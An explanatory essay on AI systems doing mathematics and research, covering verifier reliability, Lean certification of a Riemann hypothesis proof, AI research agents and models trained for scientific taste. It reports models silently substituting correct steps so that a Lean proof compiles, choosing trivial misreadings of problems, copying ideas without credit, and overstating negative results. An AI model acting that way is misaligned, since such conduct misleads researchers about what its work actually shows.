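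$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a system's proposals are right one time in twenty ($p=0.05$) and a verifier accepts 95% of the right ones ($s=0.95$). Out of 10,000 proposals, 500 are right and 9,500 are wrong.

| | Loose verifier ($f=0.1$) | Strict verifier ($f=0.001$) |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 475 | 475 |
| Wrong results accepted | 950 | 9.5 |
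| Share of accepted results that are right | 33% | 98% |

With the loose verifier, two out of three accepted results are wrong, so a researcher would have to check each one before using it. With the strict verifier, about one in fifty is wrong.

The value of $s$ matters much less. If the strict verifier threw out half of all the right results, the system would lose those discoveries, but 96% of the results the verifier accepted would still be right. If the loose verifier never rejected a right result, the share of its accepted results that were right would rise only from 33% to 34%.

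Errors also build up when a system relies on its own earlier work. If a new result depends on ten accepted ones, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, there is about an 82% chance that all ten are right. With the loose verifier, that chance is about one in 59,000.

The formula treats $f$ as fixed, so it overrates a system that keeps revising until the verifier accepts the result. Suppose a problem is beyond the system's ability, and it makes a thousand different wrong attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of being accepted. The chance that the verifier accepts at least one is then 63%. A verifier that is reliable enough for a few submissions from people may be much too unreliable for a large search.

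### An audit of 700 problems

Aletheia uses a language model as its verifier. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's online database then listed as open. The verifier passed 212 answers, and Feng and colleagues had mathematicians grade them. The graders reached a clear verdict on 200 and found the other 12 ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended.

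Of the 200 answers, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. The other 63 (31.5%) were technically right, but only 13 of those (6.5% of the 200) answered the question Erdős meant. The remaining 50 were mathematically valid but relied on a misreading that often made the question trivial. Feng and colleagues found that when the wording was at all ambiguous, the model tended to use the reading that was easiest to answer, even if an expert would never have considered it.

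Even the 13 were mostly not new. Five pointed to a solution already in print, and four more matched a published solution that the auditors found later. Two solved only one part of a multi-part problem. The remaining two were complete solutions and, as far as the auditors could tell, new. The auditors also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without recognizing or crediting the source.

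A proof checker such as Lean would have rejected the 137 flawed arguments as written. It would have accepted all 50 misreadings if the formal statements had contained the same errors. Then 63 answers would have passed, and only about one in five of them would have answered the intended question. So even with a perfect proof checker, $f$ can be well above zero when people have not settled what the question means.

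The audit used a model from November 2025, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems. In February, the same agent, using newer models, worked on the ten problems of the First Proof challenge. It gave no answer to four, and for each of the other six, most of the experts consulted judged at least one of its two attempts correct. The problems were precisely stated lemmas that mathematicians had already proved, so the base rate was probably also higher than in the audit. Even so, the agent misread the question in one of its attempts.

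### What Lean's kernel checks

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a *type*, which is a description of a kind of object, and a proof as a program that produces an object of that type. For example, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, checks that each function receives the type of input it needs and that the final output has the type that expresses the theorem.

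Mathematicians and models usually write these programs using *tactics*, commands that fill in routine steps automatically. A tactic can be as complicated as its programmer likes, because the kernel checks its output. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells users that they don't have to trust him or his automation, only the kernel.

Kernels are software too, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs them all on the same tests. If two kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one has a bug. The site's entries include kernels written in Rust, Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX.

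A language model produces text that is statistically likely, while a kernel applies fixed rules to each step, regardless of how persuasive the argument sounds. Because of this difference, the check is not circular, even though one computer is checking another's output.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that even with a perfect kernel, the user still has to check some things. A file can add its own axioms, and the proof is worthless if one of them amounts to the conclusion. A file can also use the keyword `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will then accept everything that depends on it. Both problems are easy to detect because Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but it is harder to check that the formal statement matches the intended one.

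### Certifying the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis fills 175,187 files of Lean code. The day after he released it, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a log of his own checks.

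The simplest check was to compile the files. Sutherland and dozens of other people compiled all of them without an error, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. But Lean source files can contain code that runs during compilation, and malicious code might interfere with the result. The checkers therefore also worked from an *export*, a list of definitions and proof steps that contains no code to run. Rute (2025) had asked on Lean's discussion forum for an official tool that would replay exported proofs in this way and track their axioms.

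Several independent checkers accepted the proof. According to Sutherland's log, as reported in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, took about 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint. A checker written in Lean itself, lean4lean, accepted every file after Sutherland raised a computation limit that five files had hit. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 22 November a replay of the complete export in Lean's official kernel was still running, according to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), though that kernel had already accepted the files separately.

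All this shows that the code proves something, but not that it proves the Riemann hypothesis. To check that, the communities compared its main theorem with a formal statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they wrote that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They wrote it well before the proof existed, so they could not have tailored it to fit. The statement is the usual hypothesis, except that it also excludes $s=1$, because the zeta function is infinite there and Lean has to assign it a stand-in value.

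Software can do the comparison. According to its listing in Lean's package index, SafeVerify checks that a file of submitted proofs matches a reference file stating the intended theorems. This matters because a submission could use the name "zeta" for a different function. For the Riemann proof, two independent comparison tools confirmed that the statements were the same.

So a person who doubts the result needs to read one short statement and the definitions it relies on, instead of 17 million lines. There is also some evidence that the definitions are right. Loeffler and Stoll's project used the same theory to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes, which would have been difficult if the function were badly defined. Sutherland used the new proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

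With a verifier this strict, the base rate hardly matters. People have announced many false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, so suppose that only one claim in 10,000 is right. If a wrong proof has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing all the checks, the formula gives an accepted proof a 99.999% chance of being right. The figures are invented, but they show why mathematicians could accept such a claim from an unusual source within a day.

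The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which Dirichlet introduced to study primes, but no wider class of functions. It also doesn't establish who had the ideas or whether the proof properly credits earlier work, which Feng and colleagues list among things formal verification can't guarantee. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, unwire.hk reports.

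### When the paper and the code differ

OpenAI published a paper on the Navier–Stokes problem and accompanying Lean code, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the mathematics differs in places.

They introduce the problem with a school-level example. The polynomial $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$, because it equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The team gave GPT‑6 Astra a wrong proof of this fact, based on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at $x=0$, where the polynomial is 1. Astra returned a Lean proof that compiled, but only because it had used the correct factors without saying so. A reader who assumed that the compiled proof confirmed the original argument would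 have been mistaken.

Something similar happened in the Navier–Stokes work, except that nobody has shown the written argument to be wrong. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation $N\varphi=F$, where $N$ takes the derivative in a fixed direction. The paper controls the first $m$ derivatives of the solution $\varphi$ using bounds on the first $m+4$ derivatives of $F$. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs $m+5$, so the code supports only a weaker version of the lemma. The paper and the code also bound the pressure using substantially different arguments, and their bounds are hard to compare.

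Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to the way a model translates a proof. The model writes Lean code using the paper as a guide, submits the code to the checker and revises it until the checker accepts it. No step in this loop compares the code's reasoning with the paper's. If a step in the paper's proof is invalid, the model can succeed only by replacing it.

None of this puts the theorem in doubt. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But if people borrow a lemma from the paper, the Lean certificate may not cover the paper's version of it. If they study the paper to learn why fluids can break down, they are relying on an argument that still needs a human referee.

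Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no computer program can always do. This result concerns the worst cases, so comparing a particular paper with its code may still be feasible. When the team asked Astra about each of the two suspicious passages, it took a little over three minutes to describe the discrepancy, and confirming by hand that it was right took longer.

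### The Yang–Mills existence proof

In the Yang–Mills case, the difficulty lies in the statement itself. Yang–Mills theory is the framework physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Its Millennium problem is to prove both that a mathematically rigorous version of the theory exists and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved existence.

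OpenAI gave the material to five outside physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied. Mint reports that the physicists had checked whether about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the stated problem. They relied on the computer to check the proof, and said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page text that came with the code.

The Riemann checkers divided the work in much the same way, but they had an agreed definition to compare with. Yang–Mills is a quantum field theory, and Peter Woit of Columbia University had pointed out in March, in *Formalization of QFT?*, that there is no accepted definition of one. He was discussing a different Lean project, and objected that its five-axiom definition suited one simple kind of field but not those that matter in fundamental physics. Someone also has to choose what "exists" means for Yang–Mills, and if the choice is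 weak, even a valid proof would establish a less valuable theorem.

Physicists can construct such a theory in a finite box and then let the box grow until it fills all of space. According to HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, OpenAI's paper acknowledges that its proof does not show that the result is unique, so different ways of enlarging the box might lead to different theories. The proof also does not address the mass gap.

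The committee kept the long text private for about a month, so outsiders couldn't examine the argument. It released the text and its assessments in late November. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit says the assessments mainly check that the Lean code matches the claims made in words. He calls the text "slop" and rejects the idea that half of the Millennium problem is solved. But he concedes in a comment that if Lean has verified something new and important, a reader knows the paper contains something worthwhile and may find it worth digging out. He sees no such reason to read a long machine-written physics paper that has no formal check.

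Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, is more positive and calls the proof a "very important milestone". He says it builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, which had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He doesn't expect it to change how physicists work.

### Whether a proof that nobody understands is a proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a result like Alpöge's, which he himself does not fully understand, is not a proof in the full sense.

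1. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle any of them can go back and check.
2. To do this, a proof has to be intelligible, so that experts can grasp the ideas that make the theorem true, and shareable, so that they can pass those ideas on.
3. Ordinary written proofs have gaps and small mistakes, yet they still establish their conclusions. The usual explanation is that someone could in principle expand them into complete formal proofs, which is why many people regard formal proof as the ideal.
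4. But a machine can check a formal proof without anyone grasping its ideas, so a formal proof can be correct and still be unintelligible.
5. The recent AI proofs have not given people insight or understanding.

They conclude that these results lack what makes a proof valuable, and that mathematicians should adopt an ideal of proof that includes understanding.

The argument is weakest where it connects understanding to justification. Someone who accepts the Riemann proof relies on a computer and on a kernel that other people wrote, but she doesn't have to take Alpöge's or Sutherland's word for anything. She can download the files, choose among several kernels and run the check herself, and a kernel is small enough for an expert to read. A mathematician who cites a theorem from an unfamiliar field usually has less to go on, because she trusts the author and a referee. So the first premise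 doesn't rule out machine-checked proofs, unless running a program counts as taking someone's word.

The second premise combines two things a proof can do, which are to show *that* a theorem is true and to show *why*. De Toffoli and Duede are right that a mathematician who runs nanoda for half an hour learns nothing about why the zeros lie on a line. But the fifth premise describes the present situation and may stop being true. If someone publishes a clear account of the chain of theta lifts next year, Alpöge's 17 million lines will become part of a proof in the full sense without any change to the code. It seems simpler to say that the theorem already has a proof that people don't yet understand.

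On this view, a verified proof can be useful before anyone understands it. Many papers in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and with a verified proof of it, their conclusions would no longer depend on an assumption. People trying to understand the proof would also know in advance that it contains no fatal error, unlike the first readers of a long human proof. Their work would be *proof digestion*, which means finding the main ideas in a correct proof, shortening it, and connecting it to what people already know.

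In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen describes starting to digest a proof that OpenAI had sent him. It concerns whether repeating a game many times in parallel makes it harder for players who share quantum entanglement to win every round, a question Yuen had published on himself. He presumed the proof was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean version, but expected to need time to understand it. He could already see that it began where his own paper had stopped and that its tricks were probably familiar to specialists in neighbouring fields. OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning helped him less, because it presents the crucial step as a leap of intuition.

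The time it takes to understand a proof varies a great deal. For the unit distance problem, the mathematicians who examined the proof soon had a simpler version. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had released a draft exposition of the Riemann proof by 22 November. The 166-page Navier–Stokes paper was harder to understand. In September James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it, according to the Bulgarian article *AI reши задача на 90 години*. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper wasn't written for people and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

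Maynard was also one of 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, who signed a letter on 11 September about the race to solve famous problems. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes their view that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Someone can hold this view and still accept the theorems as true. The worry is that mathematicians have often developed new ideas while struggling with an unsolved problem, and reading a finished solution may not have the same effect. Understanding a proof also takes experts' time, and AI companies can produce proofs much faster than experts can read them.

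Understanding matters for a second reason if the aim is a foundational advance. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be very useful, because anyone could import the result into a new proof with a single line, without reading the original proof. But for the method to change number theory, somebody would have to recognise it in the code and see where else it applies.

Models can also help explain a proof, but Lean can't confirm that a prose summary gives the real reason the proof works. The machine-written summary that Alpöge relied on for Claude's parts of the proof therefore has no formal guarantee of being right.

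## Choosing which questions to study

People chose the problems that the mathematical AI systems of 2026 worked on, and mathematicians had agreed for decades that solving the famous ones would matter. Most research groups have no list of problems already agreed to be important. They have to decide what to work on for the next year before they know whether the work will succeed or whether anyone will care about the result. An AI system that set its own agenda would have to do the same.

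### What the choice requires

A researcher who is considering a question has to estimate how much an answer would matter, how likely she is to find one, and whether somebody already has. A rough formula shows how these estimates combine. If $v$ is the value of an answer, $q$ the chance of finding it, $k$ the chance that it is already in the literature and $c$ the cost of trying, then the expected return on her effort is

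$$\frac{(1-k)\,q\,v}{c}$$

Suppose a celebrated problem has a value of 1,000 and a researcher has one chance in a thousand of solving it. A modest problem has a value of 10, she has an even chance of solving it, and there is a 20% chance that someone else already has. If both problems require the same resources, the celebrated one scores 1 and the modest one scores 4, so she picks the modest one. But if she has underestimated her chances on the celebrated problem by a factor of ten, its score should be 10, and she has made the wrong choice. Because the factors are multiplied, one bad estimate can lead to the wrong choice even when the others are right.

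The estimates also differ in how quickly a researcher can find errors in them. A literature search can correct $k$ within minutes, and an attempt at the problem corrects $q$ within days or months, but the value $v$ may take decades to become clear.

### From idea to paper in The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist takes machine-learning research from an idea to a reviewed paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that developed the system, says the first version started from working code that people supplied, such as a simple training run. The second writes its code from scratch.

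In both versions, a user names a subfield and a language model proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for experiments. In the first version, the model also scores its ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, which correspond roughly to $v$, $k$ and $q$. It then searches a database of papers in up to ten rounds and discards ideas too close to published work.

The second version runs its experiments as a branching search. It gets a basic program working, tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and then removes components one at a time to see which matter. Each branch is a program that can run for up to an hour. The system tries to repair some of the programs that crash, and a model picks the most promising of the others to extend. A model then writes the paper from the system's notes and plots. Finally, a component called the Automated Reviewer produces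 five reviews and merges them into a decision to accept or reject.

Lu and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its decisions. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data, its *balanced accuracy* (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 66%. Human reviewers scored the same in a 2021 experiment at another conference. However, the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the rejected papers, while the human reviewers accepted 17%. This is a serious weakness in a filter for machine-written papers. If only one paper in twenty deserves acceptance, a paper that passes the Automated Reviewer has an 8% chance of deserving it, according to the formula for accepted results in the previous section. With the human error rates, the chance is 13%.

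With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, got scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The other two scored below it. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned from the start. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team thought none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference.

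People had also filtered the system's output at each stage, keeping what looked most promising. Lu and colleagues point out that without the filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. But picking good ideas from among poor ones is a large part of choosing a question, and people did some of that here. Their final criteria were fairly mechanical, though: the idea had to fit the workshop's theme, the code had to work and implement the idea, and the formatting had to be right.

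The first version did poorly in an independent test by Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They ran it with GPT‑4o, a 2024 model, and asked for ways to save energy in recommender systems. They supplied two example ideas, and the system added ten of its own and labelled all twelve novel. But one of its ideas, micro-batching, was a well-known technique, and one of the supplied examples had already been published under the same name. The system's paper on that example cited none of the earlier work. The system also scored ideas for interestingness and feasibility, but the scores had no effect on what it did next. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The system's reviewer at that time was far too strict. It rejected nine of ten human papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

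Lu and colleagues found that newer models produce better papers, though they measured quality with the Automated Reviewer. Jeff Clune, a senior member of the team, hopes that communities of such agents will one day build on their own discoveries, according to UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026). A system's questions would then come from its own earlier results, and a poor early choice would affect everything after it.

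### Copied ideas

Early systems often misjudged novelty, which should be the easiest of the three estimates to check. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 machine-written research documents and asked them to look for similar earlier work, rather than judge how novel the documents seemed. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one, and the researchers who wrote the original papers checked these cases. These documents did not credit their sources, and plagiarism-detection software missed the copying.

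The wording of the task probably made a large difference. A reviewer who has never seen the source will tend to rate a copied idea as new, so novelty scores based on impressions are likely to be too high. *AgentRxiv* (2025), a project on collaborative research by AI agents, ran its best papers through three plagiarism detectors and found no plagiarism, but this is not very reassuring given Gupta and Pruthi's result. The project's manual inspection is more informative. It found that the better results were mostly small variations on existing algorithms.

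This evidence comes from models of early 2025 or earlier. Agents now search the literature much more thoroughly, but the problem remains, as the already published construction in the unclonable encryption work showed.

### Ideas before and after execution

An idea can be new and still not work. In an earlier study, Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang of Stanford found that experts in language processing rated a model's research ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), they tested what happens when people carry the ideas out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to 19 human ideas and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The researchers each spent about 100 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the core method. Reviewers then scored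 the projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not whether they were worse than the human ones.

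Part of the reason is that reviewers have to guess whether a bare idea will work, but can look at the results of a finished project. The way the agent chose its ideas may also have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it generated 4,000 candidates for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The most attractive of several thousand ideas will tend to look better than it is, and the human experts had no such pool to pick from.

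The experts who scored the ideas beforehand were not good judges either. Their scores were only weakly related to the scores after execution, and the AI ideas they found most exciting tended to turn out less exciting than the rest. A model trained to imitate these first impressions would learn very little about which projects succeed.

### Choices within a project

Even when someone else has set the question, a researcher still decides which hypothesis to try first, how thoroughly to test it and when to give up on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on this kind of decision. They took the central questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. They chose papers that were not yet public so that an agent could not look up the answers. One question was whether a language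 model's personality can be divided into traits that people can adjust separately by changing the numbers inside the network. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, GPU time and full web access. It could get criticism from outside AI reviewing tools and from a separate agent that saw only the finished paper. The original authors then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

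The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed computing environments. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections. They criticized poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow and writing that was very hard to understand, though they found a few minor results interesting.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the authors' own early ideas, but the agents followed them up poorly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The alarm agent tried six approaches in 14 hours, rejected all of them, and then argued that no alarm of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, the original paper's lead author, called that conclusion "a huge leap."

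The agents had mostly used small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and a negative result from a weak test is poor evidence against a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being right, and a test gives a positive result 20% of the time if the hypothesis is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. After a negative result, the hypothesis still has a 27% chance of being right. If the test instead gave a positive result 90% of the time when the hypothesis was right, a negative result would cut that chance to 4%. The agents began with their most ambitious hypotheses and dropped each one after a weak test, so they were left with the least interesting ones.

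The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT‑5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw much the same failures. The agent found real data of the right kind, but it used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

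Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions themselves, and were co-authors of the evaluation. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its sweeping negative claim. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models. Their results date from August 2026, before the release of GPT‑6 Astra.

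The agents in these two projects, unlike an agent that can check its proofs in Lean, had no reliable way to tell whether a line of research was worth another day of work.

### Training a model to judge research

Developers could try to train AI systems to choose which questions to study, but they need a measure on which to base the reward. The main candidates are citations, reviewers' scores and rubrics, which are checklists written by experts.

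Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations. They define the impact of a paper $p$ as the total number of citations it can expect to receive:

$$I(p)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

Here $c_t(p)$ is the number of new citations in year $t$ after publication. For training, they used actual citation counts to build 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. A model called Scientific Judge read both titles and abstracts and was rewarded for picking the more cited paper. Using citations to measure importance lets a computer mark the model's answers.

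The best version of Scientific Judge picked correctly for 82.7% of the test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT‑5.4 Thinking reached 81.6% without this training. Scientific Judge did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. It also predicted which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores (88.5% correct) and which of two papers had attracted more attention online (86.3%). Training still helped when Tong and colleagues matched the papers by author and institution, so the improvement does not come only from recognizing well-known groups' work.

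They then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-ups to a given paper. Scientific Thinker writes several proposals, the judge compares every pair, and each proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A proposal that beats three of its four rivals gets 0.75. Three other language models picked the trained model's ideas over those of the untrained one 81.5% of the time. But the figure was 73% when Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Thinker with an ordinary model as the judge, one not trained on citations. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write proposals that language models rate highly. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the Stanford study is a good reason not to trust ratings of ideas that haven't been tried.

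Tong and colleagues take the result about online attention as a sign that Scientific Judge has learned something general about scientific value, but the result could also mean that the model has learned which topics are popular. In an example they give of its reasoning, the model considers "citation momentum" among other factors. They admit that important papers sometimes attract few citations at first. This is a particular problem for foundational advances, because a field may need years to adopt a new concept. Scientific Thinker also starts from the most cited recent papers, which will tend to keep it close to fashionable subjects. If many laboratories used the same judge, they could all pursue the same questions.

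Reviewers' scores have a different weakness because reviewers disagree. NeurIPS has twice had two committees assess the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A model trained on enough reviews could average out the random part of this disagreement, but not any prejudices that most reviewers share. Compared with experts, models reviewing papers also put too little weight on novelty and too much on technical validity, according to work cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026).

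Rubrics could correct that balance by listing everything a good question needs, but it is hard to decide how much each item counts in a particular case. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewing agent followed the NeurIPS review form, which is a kind of rubric, and found the most damaging flaws. But it listed them among so many minor complaints that the agents gave every criticism similar weight.

A system could also learn taste from one researcher at a time, as in *TIGER* (2026) and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026). This might preserve some of the variety that a single measure of impact would remove, though the system's taste would still come from a person.

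### Whether choosing questions is a form of prediction

If a good question is one whose answer other researchers go on to use, choosing well means predicting what they will use. AI systems can learn from millions of past papers, far more than any scientist could read. Tong and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with more data and larger models, and that an AI judge trained only on computer science also got better at judging mathematics and physics. Matching human performance would not require very high accuracy, since the experts in the Stanford study were poor at predicting which ideas would succeed.

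Scientific Judge's 83% accuracy on pairs of published papers probably overstates how well it would choose between two proposals. The model reads abstracts, which usually include the results, but a researcher has to choose her question before she has any results. Published papers are also a biased sample, since they leave out most failed projects and all the questions that nobody pursued.

Better data could fix much of this. Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict how an idea will turn out when executed, and using the outcomes to search for better ideas. This might be affordable in machine learning, because the experiments run on computers. Beel and colleagues paid only about $6 in model fees per paper in 2025, though the papers were bad. Such data would improve a system's estimate of $q$, the chance that an idea works. It would improve the estimate of $v$ much less, because an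 experiment can succeed even if nobody needed it.

Those who think choosing questions is a separate ability can also point to Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which made bad decisions despite having decent hypotheses and mostly accurate criticism. A better predictor would not have helped much if the agents had responded to its low scores by adding more caveats. But developers might be able to train agents to make better decisions too, by rewarding them for the outcome of a whole project, including the decision to abandon an approach.

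The objection that seems hardest to answer is that foundational advances change what a field considers important, while a model trained on past citations learns what mattered before the change. The model might still recognise some of these advances, since earlier breakthroughs may have features in common. But it has few examples to learn from, and high accuracy on ordinary papers is not evidence that it can recognise foundational ones.

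King argues that people should judge AI scientists by what they discover, and should count the human work hidden in each result. A fair test of how well a system chooses questions would have the system and a group of experts each list proposals. Researchers would then work on a random sample from both lists without knowing which list each proposal came from. They could compare success rates within a year or so, but would have to wait much longer to see which answers other scientists used.

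## Forming new concepts and theories

Some questions have no good answer in the terms a field already uses. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones and never back by itself. They could not explain this with energy, because the total energy is the same whichever way the heat goes. Rudolf Clausius found the quantity they needed by dividing the heat that a body gains or loses by its absolute temperature. If 600 joules pass from a large body at 300 kelvin to another at 200, the first loses 2 units of this quantity and the second gains 3, so the total rises by 1. Heat flowing back by itself would lower the total, which never happens. Clausius named the quantity *entropy* in 1865, and physicists now use it for questions he never considered, including some about black holes.

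People disagree about whether an AI system could take a step like this. In *Two critical updates re*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw no evidence over the summer that GPT‑6 Astra could build theory. In a July lecture, Terence Tao had distinguished building theory from solving open problems.

### The argument from training data

Some sceptics think that the way developers train language models settles the matter. Their argument has three premises:

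1. Training fits a model to existing text.
2. A new theory requires concepts that are absent from that text.
3. A model fitted to a body of text cannot produce what is absent from it.

If all three are true, no language model can produce a new theory.

The first premise is true of pretraining but not of the training that follows. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can strengthen ways of arguing that nobody has written down. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, was given only the rules of chess and learned to play better than any person by playing against itself. But the rules of chess determine who has won, and no automatic check separates good concepts from bad ones, so the premise is closer to true for theories than for proofs or chess.

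In the second premise, "absent" could mean that nobody has written the concept down, or that nobody could express it in the existing vocabulary. Entropy was absent only in the first sense, since Clausius defined it using heat and temperature, which physicists already understood. The same is true of most new concepts, because their inventors have to explain them to colleagues who know only the old ones.

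The third premise depends on the second sense. A model that has learned what heat, temperature and division are has everything it needs to write Clausius's definition. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so what matters is how small that probability is. Suppose that stating a new idea takes 40 tokens and that the model gives each one a 30% chance on average. The chance of writing all 40 is then about one in $10^{21}$, and nobody could find the idea by repeated sampling. If earlier reasoning raised the average to 80%, the chance would be about one in 7,500. So the argument suggests that a model will need something in the problem to lead it to a new concept, but it doesn't show that the model cannot form one.

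In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) accepts that larger models can master any pattern in their data, but thinks they learn only correlations. Scientists also need to know what would happen if they changed something, and to imagine worlds in which a known law fails. He thinks a system can get this knowledge only by acting on the world or by using a reliable causal model of it.

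The argument that a model can't learn causes from observations alone is more convincing for raw measurements than for text. A table of readings shows that barometers fall before storms, but not whether pushing the needle down would cause one. A physics textbook explains that it wouldn't, so a model can learn causal facts by reading about other people's experiments. But a new theory may depend on experiments nobody has done, and a model can't learn their results by reading.

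Duraisamy also cites Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. He concludes that computation alone cannot discover every truth about nature. Even if he is right, people haven't discovered every truth either, and an AI system needs to find only one new theory to make a foundational advance.

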